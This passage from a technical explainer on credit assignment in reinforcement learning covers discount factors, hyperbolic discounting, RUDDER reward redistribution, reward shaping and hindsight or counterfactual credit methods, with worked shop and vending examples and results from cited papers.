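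Even with γ above the threshold, an algorithm may not learn the better policy. Just above the threshold, walking and staying have almost the same discounted value, although walking earns far more in the long run. Denis tested this with a learning algorithm that is guaranteed, with high probability, to find a policy within a chosen tolerance of the best discounted value. With γ less than a ten-billionth above the threshold and a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm learned to stay in all five runs, after about 26 billion samples each. With γ raised slightly, to 0.85, it learned to walk in all five runs, after about 100 billion samples each. The first setting was extreme, and few developers would land so close to a threshold by accident, but it shows that a policy with nearly the best discounted value can still have a much lower average reward.

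Setting γ very close to 1 makes learning harder. Dewanto and Gallagher review results in which the data or computation required grows with 1/(1−γ). Schneckenreither adds that the term ρ/(1−γ), where ρ is the average reward, raises every state's value by the same large amount. In one of his examples, with an average reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the better of two actions has a value of 100.502 and the worse has 100.482. A neural network that is wrong by a tenth of a percent could easily rank them in the wrong order. His algorithm estimates the average reward separately and subtracts it, so the agent compares much smaller numbers.

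### When a shorter horizon helps

A low γ can produce better policies even when the developer cares about the long run. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the γ that the developer uses to judge a policy from the γ that the agent uses to compute it. Their agent estimates a model of its environment from limited data, then finds the best policy for that model. They generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions each, gave the agent between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten steps, and judged every policy with γ = 0.99. The γ that produced the best policies rose as the agent got more data, but even with 50 trajectories it averaged less than about 0.65.

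Their explanation is overfitting, which means treating accidents of the data as real patterns. If γ is 0 and the agent knows the rewards, it takes the action with the highest immediate reward, regardless of errors in its model. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on where each action leads. When γ is near 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in these environments could be optimal, and a small sample can easily favour the wrong one.

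Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss from using γ instead of the developer's γ*. With probability at least 1−δ:

loss ≤ R·(γ* − γ) / ((1−γ*)(1−γ)) + (2R/(1−γ)²)·√( ln(2·S·A·P/δ) / (2n) )

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and P is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The agent has n samples of every action in every state. The first term is the loss from planning less far ahead, which more data can't reduce. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which falls with more data or a lower γ.

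The formula explains the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing γ. For ten states, two actions, 50 samples, δ = 0.05, γ* = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and P = 1,024, it limits the loss to 164R, but no policy can lose more than 100R. Denis makes the same objection to such bounds generally. The experiments are therefore better evidence. In another experiment, a planner searched up to 20 steps ahead in a benchmark game whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps. An intermediate depth always scored best, and the best depth increased when the planner could run more simulations.

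*On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) continues this work by splitting the loss into bias and variance. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a related result that, in tasks with few rewards, a lower γ can reduce errors in the value estimates more than it distorts the goal.

This seems to contradict Denis, but the environments differ. In Jiang and colleagues' random environments, each action leads to one of five states chosen at random, so the effects of a single decision probably fade within a few steps and a short horizon misses little. In Denis's corridor, the whole benefit lies at the far end. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation, computing policies from one part of the data and testing them on the rest. In their experiments, this did almost as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data. However, cross-validation can't reveal a late harm unless the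 harm occurs in the data.

### Hyperbolic discounting and several horizons

The survival argument for discounting assumes that the agent knows the risk of ending at each step. Fedus and colleagues consider what happens if it doesn't. Suppose the risk is constant but unknown, and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the survival probability over those beliefs gives a weight at delay t of:

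1/(1 + kt)

*Hyperbolic discounting* multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.01, a reward 100 steps away keeps 50% of its weight and one 1,000 steps away keeps 9%, compared with 0.004% under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99. The weight falls more slowly because a process that has lasted 1,000 steps probably has a low risk of ending at each step.

Many experiments suggest that people and animals discount roughly in this way. Someone might prefer $1 million today to $1.1 million tomorrow, but prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. An agent with these preferences may plan to wait for the larger sum and then take the smaller one on day 365. Discounting with a fixed γ never causes such a reversal.

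Temporal-difference learning relies on the same γ applying at every step, so it can't use hyperbolic weights directly. Fedus and colleagues get around this by learning many value estimates at once, each with its own γ, and combining them. This works because a hyperbolic weight is an average of ordinary ones:

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

In a small test environment, the agent chose among paths of different lengths. Longer paths had larger rewards, but the agent also faced a hidden risk of dying that changed each episode. The hyperbolic estimates closely matched the paths' true values, while estimates with a single γ didn't, even when that γ led the agent to the right path.

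On Atari video games, the hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 games. But a third agent, which learned with many discount factors but chose its actions with just one, did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning about several horizons together, which probably gives the network more useful information about each situation, so it isn't good evidence for acting on hyperbolic preferences.

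Hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity, so they don't keep the total reward finite in an endless task, and Fedus and colleagues apply them only to episodes that end. Their survival argument has the same weakness as before, because it concerns only what the agent will be around to receive, which may not include the harm it causes.

### Discounting with neural networks

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) objects to discounting in endless tasks on more basic grounds. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy always exists when a table stores a separate choice for each state. A neural network can't represent every policy, and the optimal one may be among those it can't.

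Suppose a simplified network has to recommend the same supplier in summer and in winter. One supplier gives a higher discounted value in every summer state, and the other in every winter state. Neither policy is best in all states, so the definition doesn't identify an optimal one. The developer has to decide how much each state matters.

The discount factor γ has no effect on how policies rank if states are weighted by how often the agent visits them, which seems the natural weighting. When the starting state is drawn from the agent's long-run pattern of visits, every later step has the same expected reward, the average ρ. The expected discounted return is then ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + …, or ρ/(1−γ), so the policy with the highest average reward ranks first whatever γ is. Weighting by the states in which the agent begins would keep γ relevant, but a long-lived agent may never return to those states.

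In practice γ still affects behaviour, because common algorithms don't maximize that weighted sum. They choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, as in the printer example. Naik and colleagues conclude that researchers should maximize average reward directly. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats their argument and adds that a network may fail to tell actions apart when long horizons make their values nearly equal.

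The objection is weaker for tasks that end, because each policy's expected return from the start of the episode is a single number, with or without discounting. The developer can therefore always rank the policies. Naik and colleagues reply that some tasks are "episodic in name only" because their episodes are so long.

### Steps, tokens and the end of the episode

A discount factor applies per step, regardless of how much time a step takes. For a language model, its effect therefore depends heavily on whether a step is a token or a whole message. At γ = 0.9999, the effective horizon is 10,000 steps. Suppose a model running the vending business takes 2,000 actions of 500 tokens each. If each message is a step, the final balance keeps 82% of its weight in the return for the first action. Counting each token as a step puts a million steps between them and reduces that weight to about 4 × 10^(−44).

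Calendar time can pass without any discounting. If the model orders stock and its next message comes after a delivery three weeks later, those weeks count as one step or a few hundred, depending on the length of the message. Ten minutes of detailed work on a spreadsheet could count as far more steps. Per-token discounting also gives a model a reason to reach a positive final reward in fewer tokens, and to delay a negative one by writing more.

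Setting γ to 1 removes these effects by giving every reward in the episode full weight, however late it comes. This is possible whenever episodes are sure to end, because the total reward is then finite. But everything after the episode still has no weight. Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers commonly model the end of an episode as a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives zero reward.

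Suppose the vending model can buy a cheap cooling unit that fails in the thirteenth month or a better one that costs $200 more. If the two work equally well until then and the episode lasts a year, the model earns $200 more with the cheap unit, and training will favour it even with γ = 1. For the same reason, the model would have no incentive to order stock in December to sell in January.

Averaging the reward over many episodes doesn't solve this. Dewanto and Gallagher show how to turn a repeated task into an endless one by connecting each episode's end to the start of the next, but the next episode begins from the same range of starting states whatever the model did before, so the model gets a working machine again. A developer could instead add the business's estimated value to the reward on the last day, and subtract something for a cooling unit about to fail. The estimate would have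 to come from other evidence, because no training episode reaches the thirteenth month.

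## Moving a late reward back to the actions that earned it

A discount factor changes how much a late reward counts, but developers can also change when the reward arrives. If the vending model receives its whole reward on the last day of the year, they can use *reward redistribution* to spread it over the year instead, giving the largest shares on the days when the model did something that mattered. The hard part is finding those days. RUDDER, a method Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced alongside their theorems on delay, predicts the final return throughout the episode and rewards each step with the change in the prediction.

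### Why the best policy stays the same

Two decision problems are *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. Policies therefore rank in the same order in both, so the same policy is best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution always produces a return-equivalent problem. The policy and the environment determine how probable each sequence of states and actions is. Moving rewards within a sequence changes neither that probability nor the sequence's total reward, so every policy keeps its expected return. Even a poor redistribution, such as giving the whole reward in February, leaves the best policy unchanged, although it may not make that policy easier to find.

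This guarantee applies to undiscounted returns. With γ = 0.99, moving a reward of 1 from step 100 to step 0 raises its discounted value from 0.37 to 1, which could change the best policy. A developer who used discounting only to reduce noise may welcome this, because the early action now gets full credit for its late effect.

### The ideal redistribution

In the ideal case, the rewards still to come after any action add up to zero on average. The agent can then judge an action by the reward on its own step and ignore everything later. If the original problem pays only at the end, the redistributed reward that achieves this has an expected value of:

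reward at step t = Q(s(t), a(t)) − Q(s(t−1), a(t−1))

Each redistributed reward is the change in Q from the previous step, where Q is the original action value under the current policy and counts as 0 before the first step. Over an episode, these rewards sum to the last action value, which is the expected final reward, because all the other terms cancel. The later rewards average zero because each action value is already the average of the action values that may follow it. If a shopkeeper correctly expects to end the year with $4,000, tomorrow's possible forecasts must also average $4,000, so the expected change in the forecast is zero.

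A single redistributed reward still contains luck. When a good weather report raises the expected profit, the action at that step gets the increase, even if the agent was only answering a customer. This doesn't bias comparisons between actions, because any other action in the same state would have come after the same report. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an action's average redistributed reward equals its original action value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the advantages don't change.

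Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that a reward depends only on the current state and action, but rewards in the ideal redistribution also depend on the previous step. The paper proves that, in general, rewards that satisfy the usual assumption can't bring the expected future reward to zero. The ideal redistribution also applies to one particular policy, so the algorithm has to keep revising it as the agent learns.

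### The supplier example again

Suppose the shop has T = 100 steps and now keeps a log of the unrelated profit at each one. Once the shopkeeper has followed the advice, the expected total is 1 for the good supplier and 0 for the bad one, so step 0 is credited with 1 or 0. Each later profit e(t) changes the expected total by e(t), so it is credited to the step where it occurred.

In the unlucky episode described earlier, the advice was good, but the unrelated profits that followed summed to −2.3. Those losses now count only toward the later steps, and step 0 receives a credit of 1, so the update raises the probability of good advice to 0.56 instead of lowering it to 0.29.

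The assistant gets this benefit only if it judges the advice by the reward at step 0. If it adds up all the rewards that follow, it gets −1.3 again, because redistribution doesn't change the total. Pure Monte Carlo learning therefore gains nothing at the first step, and the assistant needs a method that gives most of the weight to nearby rewards.

All of this assumes that the action values are known, but they are what the agent is trying to learn. RUDDER avoids this problem through *return decomposition*, which predicts the return from the whole record of a finished episode and splits the prediction among the steps. In the shop, each total is the supplier's contribution plus 100 logged profits. A linear regression would have 102 unknowns: a constant, the supplier's effect and a weight for each logged profit. 102 sufficiently varied episodes would be enough to find them exactly, whereas comparing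 average totals takes about 3,140.

If the shop keeps no log, the regression's only input is the choice of supplier, and it needs the same 3,140 episodes. Return decomposition removes only the noise that the agent's observations can explain.

### How the algorithm works

The predictor in RUDDER is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal memory along with it. The algorithm trains the LSTM on completed episodes. After every step the network predicts the final return, and training reduces its squared error, mainly at the last step but also, with less weight, at earlier ones. If g(t) is the prediction after step t, the redistributed reward is:

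r(t) = g(t) − g(t−1)

with g = 0 before the first step. Because the predictions are imperfect, the algorithm adds a correction at the end, equal to the actual return minus everything it has already paid out. The total is then exactly right, and the agent learns from the new rewards with an ordinary method such as Q-learning or policy gradients. Its new episodes go back to the predictor as training data. A small buffer keeps the episodes with surprising returns, so that the network sees rare successes more often.

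The memory matters because an LSTM's prediction tends to change only when something worth storing has happened, so unimportant steps receive little or no reward. A network without memory has to make a new prediction of the return from each state alone. Its errors differ from one state to the next, and each difference becomes a spurious reward.

This scheme can fail because states often record what earlier actions achieved. If the state shows whether the agent is holding a key, the network can predict the reward correctly from the last state alone, without detecting when the agent picked the key up. The whole reward can then end up back on the last step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*. To prevent it, they give the network the differences between successive states. The key then appears in the input only at the step when the agent takes it, so the network has to retain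 that information to predict the return.

Before RUDDER, the same team tried to use an LSTM as an ordinary value function and failed, because returns are hardest to predict at the start of an episode. RUDDER's network can first learn to predict returns well near the end, where less is left to chance. To do so, it has to store the early events that mattered, and those events start to receive rewards while predictions made early in the episode are still poor.

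### The bomb and the choice

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small tasks that isolate the effect of delay. In one, an agent on a 31 × 31 grid starts d squares away from a time bomb, and the episode ends after about 1.5d steps. If the agent has reached the bomb by then, it has a one in two chance of a large final reward. Each move away from the bomb brings a small immediate reward, and each move towards it brings a small penalty. The best plan is to defuse the bomb and then run, but the immediate rewards encourage the agent to run from the start. At every delay tested, RUDDER reached 90% of the best possible return in fewer episodes than Q-learning, Monte Carlo learning or Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible continuations.

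Another task, The Choice, closely resembles the shop. Only the first action matters, and the right one earns a fixed bonus. The agent then moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states, and the final reward also depends on how often it visited charged ones. The table shows how many episodes each method needed, averaged over 100 runs.

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with eligibility traces |
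|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

RUDDER's learning time barely changes with the delay. At a delay of 50, it needed about 3,900 episodes, while Monte Carlo learning needed 73,000. This is strong evidence that the method works in the conditions that should suit it best, where the agent sees every random visit that affects the total, just as the shop's log shows every unrelated profit.

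The paper also describes RUDDER as exponentially faster than the other methods, but these figures don't support that. Exponential growth would multiply a method's learning time by the same factor for every ten extra steps. For Q-learning, the factor falls from 2.6 to 1.8. Monte Carlo's learning time grows only slightly faster than the delay. This is close to what the supplier calculation predicts, because the variance in this task also grows in proportion to the number of steps.

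### Potential-based shaping

Developers could add rewards to early steps long before RUDDER. The danger is that an agent may find a way to collect the extra rewards over and over without finishing the task. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this with *potential-based shaping*. The developer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

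γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, an agent that returns to its starting state gains no net reward from shaping. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards sum to the final potential minus the initial one. If both are zero, shaping leaves the total reward unchanged and is therefore a special case of reward redistribution. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) combines the two ideas to train an agent on conversations. Each turn receives the increase in potential it produces, and the last turn receives the final reward minus the credit already assigned.

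Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but doesn't necessarily remove the delay, because the original reward still arrives at the end. In the shop, a potential of zero everywhere changes nothing. A potential of 1 after good advice and 0 after bad advice would move the supplier's effect to step 0 and subtract it again at the end, as in the ideal redistribution. But choosing that potential requires already knowing what the supplier was worth.

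The Trace-Back task compares RUDDER directly with reward shaping. An agent moves around a grid, and only its first two moves affect the reward. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end. Any other pair of moves gives 50 immediately and nothing later. After the second move, the agent moves at random. The shaping potentials came from the output of RUDDER's own network, so shaping had access to similar information.

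RUDDER needed roughly 1,000 to 1,200 episodes whether the delay was 6, 10 or 20 steps. When the delay rose from 6 to 20 steps, the episodes needed rose from about 4,000 to 36,000 for the fastest shaping method, and from about 15,000 to 187,000 for Q-learning with traces. According to the paper, shaping leaves the late reward in place, so temporal-difference learning still has to carry information back from it. The comparison left out Monte Carlo learning, which the paper says solves this task very quickly because the random moves after step 2 don't affect the return. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of shaping, but not that the task needs RUDDER.

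### Fifty-two Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on Atari video games by adding it to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained PPO with and without RUDDER three times on each game, for 200 million frames each time. PPO with RUDDER had the higher average score during training, which measures learning speed, on 32 of the 52 games, and the higher final score on 29.

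These counts are weak evidence of a general improvement. If neither version were better, RUDDER would still get at least 29 wins by chance about a quarter of the time, and at least 32 about 6% of the time. The results are much clearer on four games that the authors chose because a high score depends on learning from a delayed reward. The table gives the average score over the last ten training games.

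| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

In Seaquest, RUDDER rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen. In Venture, it rewarded moving towards the treasure. In Bowling, it rewarded the actions that steered the ball into the pins, although the game doesn't award points until later.

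RUDDER made scores much worse in some other games. The final score in Hero fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which the paper attributes to spurious rewards. In Double Dunk it fell from −0.3 to −5.1 because of explaining away. The network's input there included the current frame as well as the change from the previous one, so it could probably still detect the results of earlier actions. In Qbert the predictor overfitted to the first levels, and in Breakout it learned too slowly. The score in Montezuma's Revenge stayed at zero with both versions because an agent that never finds a reward has nothing to redistribute.

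These failures happened despite a safeguard. The algorithm mixed advantages from the original and redistributed rewards according to how accurate the predictor was. It used only the original rewards if the error in the final prediction exceeded a fifth of the largest possible error.

Episode length is another limit. To save computing time, the LSTM was trained on pieces of 512 steps, and each correction to it could travel back only 128 steps. It treated the start of each piece as the start of a new episode, so it couldn't redistribute a reward to anything earlier. A Vending-Bench run of 2,000 interactions would take up about four such pieces, and the choice of a supplier in the first piece could receive credit for the final balance only through the ordinary value estimates. Those estimates also stood in for future rewards when a piece ended before the game did. Without them, the LSTM can't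 learn from an episode until it ends. For a business that runs for a year, that means one training example per real or simulated year.

### Simpler ways to split the return

Later researchers looked for decompositions that are easier to learn. The simplest, by Tanmay Gangwani, Yuan Zhou and Jian Peng (2020), gives each state-action pair the average return of the episodes that contain it. This spreads credit evenly and needs no predictor. In the shop, though, the reward for recommending a supplier would be the average total profit of the episodes that used that supplier, which is the Monte Carlo estimate again and just as noisy.

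Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, train a network to assign a reward to each state and action so that the rewards in each episode add up to the return. Normally the network would have to process every step of a long episode to learn from that one number. They instead pick K of the episode's T steps at random, add up the predicted rewards for those steps and multiply by T/K. On average, this estimate equals the full sum of predicted rewards.

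Random sampling also changes what the network learns. If a few steps have much larger rewards than the others, the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes them. Training on the squared error therefore penalises uneven rewards. The penalty is:

T² × (variance of the rewards within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K−1)/(T−1))

With K = T the penalty disappears. With K = 1 the method becomes Gangwani's even spread, divided by the length of the episode.

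Ren and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking robots whose episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, using K = 64 and 30 runs per task. They withheld the usual reward at each step and gave the agent only the sum at the end. Their method generally learned faster and reached better policies than RUDDER or the even spread. It also did better on most tasks than the same method without the penalty.

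This method suits a walking robot, whose true return is a sum of many similar rewards. It works poorly when one action among 1,000 steps decides the return. Suppose the return depends only on which supplier the assistant recommends, it recommends each of the two half the time, and later states don't show which one the shop uses. With K = 64, the rewards that minimise the training loss differ by only 0.064 between the suppliers, although the true difference is 1. The better supplier still gets the higher reward, but a small error elsewhere could hide the difference. The agent also trains on the learned rewards alone, without RUDDER's final correction, so the best policy is guaranteed to remain best only if those rewards add up to the true return.

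Expert demonstrations can also help. RUDDER can store human play in its buffer and reward an expert's key actions even when the episode went badly, because it attributes the poor result to whatever caused it. Align-RUDDER (Patil and colleagues, 2020) uses demonstrations to learn from fewer episodes.

### Using the language model as the predictor

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives an answer and receives a reward. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) redistributes that reward without training a separate network or having the model write extra text. It divides the reasoning into segments and, after each one, calculates the probabilities the language model assigns to the correct answer and to a reference solution. A segment's share of the reward depends on how much it raised those probabilities.

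The researchers compared RREDCoT with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that spreads the reward evenly over the whole response, by training a 4-billion-parameter model. RREDCoT scored higher on four of five mathematics tests. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, the score rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, but on the 2025 AIME it fell from 60.0% to 58.3%. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so even the larger difference is less than two questions. Training with RREDCoT also took 1.5 to 2 times as much computing as training with GRPO.

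The main version needs a correct answer and a worked solution in advance. Mathematics datasets often supply both, but there is no reference solution for a task like running a shop. Ielanskyi and colleagues also tried using the model's own answers, which works only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

### When the predictor follows the wrong clue

A predictor learns which events tend to come before a high return, and some of those events may have done nothing to cause it. Suppose the vending model sends its suppliers thank-you notes mostly when business is good, and the predictor has not yet learned to use the sales figures. The predictor's forecast will rise whenever the model sends a note, so redistribution will reward the note. The total reward is still correct because later steps receive less, but if the model learns mainly from immediate rewards, it will start sending more notes.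 Eventually notes will appear in bad years too, and further training should teach the predictor to ignore them.

Some newer methods try to choose more directly which steps to credit. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes an algorithm that builds a graph of explanations for what happened in an episode and moves reward back along it. If an event that explains the outcome has its own explanation, the algorithm can pass reward further back. If an explanation is wrong, the reward can go to the wrong step. As in RUDDER, the timing of the reward changes but the total doesn't.

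*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tests two versions of another approach, which looks for the few decisions that matter and concentrates credit on them. The simpler version is tested on a watch-repair task with four brands. The agent decides at the start whether to repair a watch and learns the profit 50 steps later. Repairing gains an average of 3.5 for two of the brands and loses an average of 1.5 for the other two, but random transport costs give individual results a standard deviation of about 11.

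The algorithm counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. It discards the parts that vary regardless of what the agent does, then averages the full return for each choice in the situations that remain. In all 20 runs, it identified the one part of the state that the agent controlled. It took an average of 1,532 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER, a statistically significant difference.

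However, Selvakumar doesn't compare the method with a plain table of average returns. The random transport counters should still be at zero when the agent makes its decision, so a plain table would group the episodes the same way the method does. The result may therefore show mainly that simple averaging beats an LSTM when there are only four situations and one decision.

The other version trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by calling software tools. Here the algorithm can't test which parts of the state the agent controls, so it marks every turn that changes something, such as saving or deleting a file. It then retrieves the six marked turns whose tool output shares the most vocabulary with the final output and gives them most of the credit. The baseline gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

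At the last training step, this method succeeded on 22 of 48 attempts (46%) and the baseline on 17 of 48 (35%). Each result comes from a single training run. The gain came from tasks of medium difficulty. The new method did slightly worse than the baseline on the easiest tasks, and neither solved any of the hardest. Selvakumar presents the result as a demonstration, not as confirmation that the method works.

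Shared vocabulary is also a crude sign that a turn mattered. If the agent saves a draft, deletes it and then saves a better one, the output from both saves may closely resemble the final output, although only the second save contributed to it.

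## Working out whether an action made a difference

A method that assigns credit by predicting the return can credit a vending model for sending thank-you notes that accompany good business but don't cause it. To rule that out, a method has to estimate whether the outcome would have been different if the model had done something else. Researchers have developed several methods for this since 2018, but they measure somewhat different things, and some need information that an ordinary record of events doesn't contain.

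### What credit measures

Pignatelli and colleagues put the competing measures of credit into one form. An *assignment function* K takes a context, an action and a goal, and returns a number for the action's influence:

K(context, action, goal) = influence

The context always describes the present situation, and it can also include the past or facts about what happened afterwards. The goal may be a high return, a particular state, or some other feature of the outcome. Credit assignment means estimating K from experience.

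Several choices of K fit this definition, including action value, advantage, and a *causal contrast*, which compares the result of an action with the result of an alternative. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) traces this idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. On their account, an earlier event causes a later one if the later one would not have happened without it. The paper measures a decision's effect as the expected reward when the agent takes it, minus the expected reward when the agent acts at random at that step and follows its policy at all others.

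Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate credit with a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, but only the first choice determines whether the final reward is 1 or 0. After a correct first choice, every later action is optimal but doesn't affect the reward. Action value still gives each later action a score of 1, the same as the choice that earned the reward. Advantage and causal contrast both give the later actions 0, because the alternatives would have led to the same reward.

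Advantage and causal contrast give different values for the first choice. If the policy makes the correct choice with probability p, the starting state has a value of p and the correct choice has an advantage of 1 − p. Once the agent has learned the task, p is 1 and the advantage is 0, although the choice still determines the outcome. The causal contrast between the correct and wrong choices stays at 1 throughout. The zero advantage is harmless in training because the policy has nothing left to improve, but someone who used advantages to explain the agent's success would miss the only choice that affected it.

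According to Pignatelli and colleagues, the choice of measure involves a trade-off. Action values are relatively easy to learn because they only describe which returns tend to follow which actions, but they can become wrong when the environment changes. Causal knowledge holds up better but is much harder to learn from experience.

### A lucky success and a redundant action

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a girl called Alice who joins a football game in a new city. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. An ordinary policy gradient method would make all of Alice's actions more likely. Subtracting the expected result doesn't help much, because before the game Alice had no reason to expect more than an even chance of winning.

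The same thing can happen in the shop with two suppliers. Suppose the assistant recommends the bad supplier and the unrelated profits happen to sum to 3. The total is then 3, which is 2.5 above the expected 0.5, so the update reinforces the bad advice. The advice's true advantage is −0.5, averaged over all the luck the shop might have. A *counterfactual* comparison keeps this year's luck and changes only the supplier. With the good supplier, the shop would have made 4 instead of 3, so the advice cost it 1.

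Redundant actions cause a different problem. Suppose the assistant can email two wholesalers, one after the other, and either would deliver all the stock the shop needs. The reward is 1 if stock arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The policy sends each email half the time, and in this episode it sends both.

| Measure | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0.25 | 0 |
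| Loss if only this email is deleted | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose an AI sends two emails, either of which would have been enough to get a shop its stock. Neither email gets credit under a simple test of what would have happened without it, because the other would still have brought the stock in. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, divides the credit by adding the actions in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the outcome. If having stock counts as 1 and having none counts as 0, the first email added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each email comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

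*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes both approaches for AI agents. Some methods delete or replace an event, rerun the rest of the task and compare the results. One of these also uses Shapley values to detect events that duplicate each other. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share responsibility after the fact, but advantage is more useful for training here, because the assistant gains nothing by sending another email once the first has gone out.

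### Hindsight credit assignment

An agent usually can't rerun an episode with one action changed. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to estimate an action's influence from ordinary episodes by calculating how likely it is that the agent took the action, given the outcome.

Let π be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and let h be the probability that it took a, given the return z that followed. Bayes' rule connects them:

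h = P(z | s, a) · π / P(z | s)

Dividing both sides by π gives:

h / π = P(z | s, a) / P(z | s)

If an action makes a return 1.8 times as likely, the action is also 1.8 times as common among episodes with that return as it is overall.

The action value is the average of z over episodes that begin with a. The same episodes can also supply the state's value, if the agent corrects for the fact that a makes some returns more common than usual. It does this by multiplying each return by P(z | s) / P(z | s, a), which equals π/h. Subtracting the state's value from the action value gives the advantage:

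A(s, a) = average of (1 − π/h) · z, over episodes that begin with a

Suppose the policy picks an action half the time (π = 0.5), but 90% of successes contain it (h = 0.9). The factor is 1 − π/h, or about 0.44, so each success after that action gets a credit of about 0.44. If half of all episodes succeed, the action leads to success 90% of the time, so its value is 0.9 and the state's value is 0.5. The advantage is the difference, 0.4, which equals the credit per success times the action's 90% success rate. When an action is irrelevant to the return, h equals π and the factor is 0, however high the return.

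The factor can also be very large in magnitude. In the same example, the alternative action appears in only 10% of successes, so its factor is 1 − 0.5/0.1 = −4. A lucky success after this worse action therefore correctly pushes the policy strongly away from it. But these rare, large corrections add noise. Even with exact values of h, the updates in this example have about eight times the variance of ordinary updates that subtract the expected result. Mesnard and colleagues point out that weighting by such ratios doesn't guarantee lower variance.

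In the shop, with T = 100 and bell-shaped random profits, knowing the exact values of h would reduce the variance of the credit for good advice from 100 to about 0.5. But these values are hard to learn from the totals. After a total of −1.3, for example, the probability that the assistant recommended the good supplier is 0.4955 instead of 0.5. Learning differences that small would take about as much data as comparing the suppliers directly.

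Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version based on later states. It multiplies each later reward by h/π − 1, where h is now the probability of the action given the state in which the reward arrived. A reward contributes nothing if the action didn't change the probability of reaching that state. The agent can also learn about actions it didn't take from a single episode, because h covers every action.

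They compared both versions with standard policy gradient methods on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs of each:

- In a five-state chain, each state offers a shortcut to the goal. The version that looks at states learned to take the shortcut faster, and it had the greatest benefit when the policy rarely tried the shortcut.
- In a task much like the shop, the first choice alone leads to a final reward of 1 or −1, with random rewards along the way and states that don't show which choice the agent made. A method that bootstrapped after three steps failed to learn. Monte Carlo learning succeeded but got worse as the noise increased. The state version coped best with noise, while the return version did about as well as Monte Carlo learning because it had to learn the distribution of the noise.
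- In a task with no delay, two actions lead to states with overlapping random rewards. Both versions beat the standard method. When the agent couldn't see which state it had reached, only the return version did.

So the better version depends on whether states or returns give clearer evidence about the action. All three tasks are tiny, and Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger neural networks to later work. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) notes that learning h is an ordinary prediction problem, since the agent's own record shows which action it took. But the paper lists learning h from limited data among the unsolved practical questions, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) treats estimating this ratio as the main practical difficulty.

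### Rewarding states and rewarding events

Using later states to assign credit can fail when those states record what the agent did. Suppose the supplier's name is printed on every box in the shop. Any later state then reveals which supplier the assistant recommended, so h is 1 for that supplier and the weight h/π − 1 is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. The method then credits the advice with all later profit, including profit from a sunny weekend, so it no longer removes any of the noise.

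*Would I have gotten that reward?*, by Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, addresses this with COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), which estimates whether the agent would still have received the same reward if it had acted differently. As Selvakumar explains, COCOA measures an action's contribution to the rewarding event instead of to the whole state in which the event happened, which reduces false credit. In the shop, a sunny weekend is equally likely with either supplier, so its profit gets a weight of zero whatever is written on the boxes.

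COCOA must learn a model to answer this question, and its credit estimates are only as good as that model. Selvakumar's counting method for small problems needs no such model but is less general.

### Separating skill from luck

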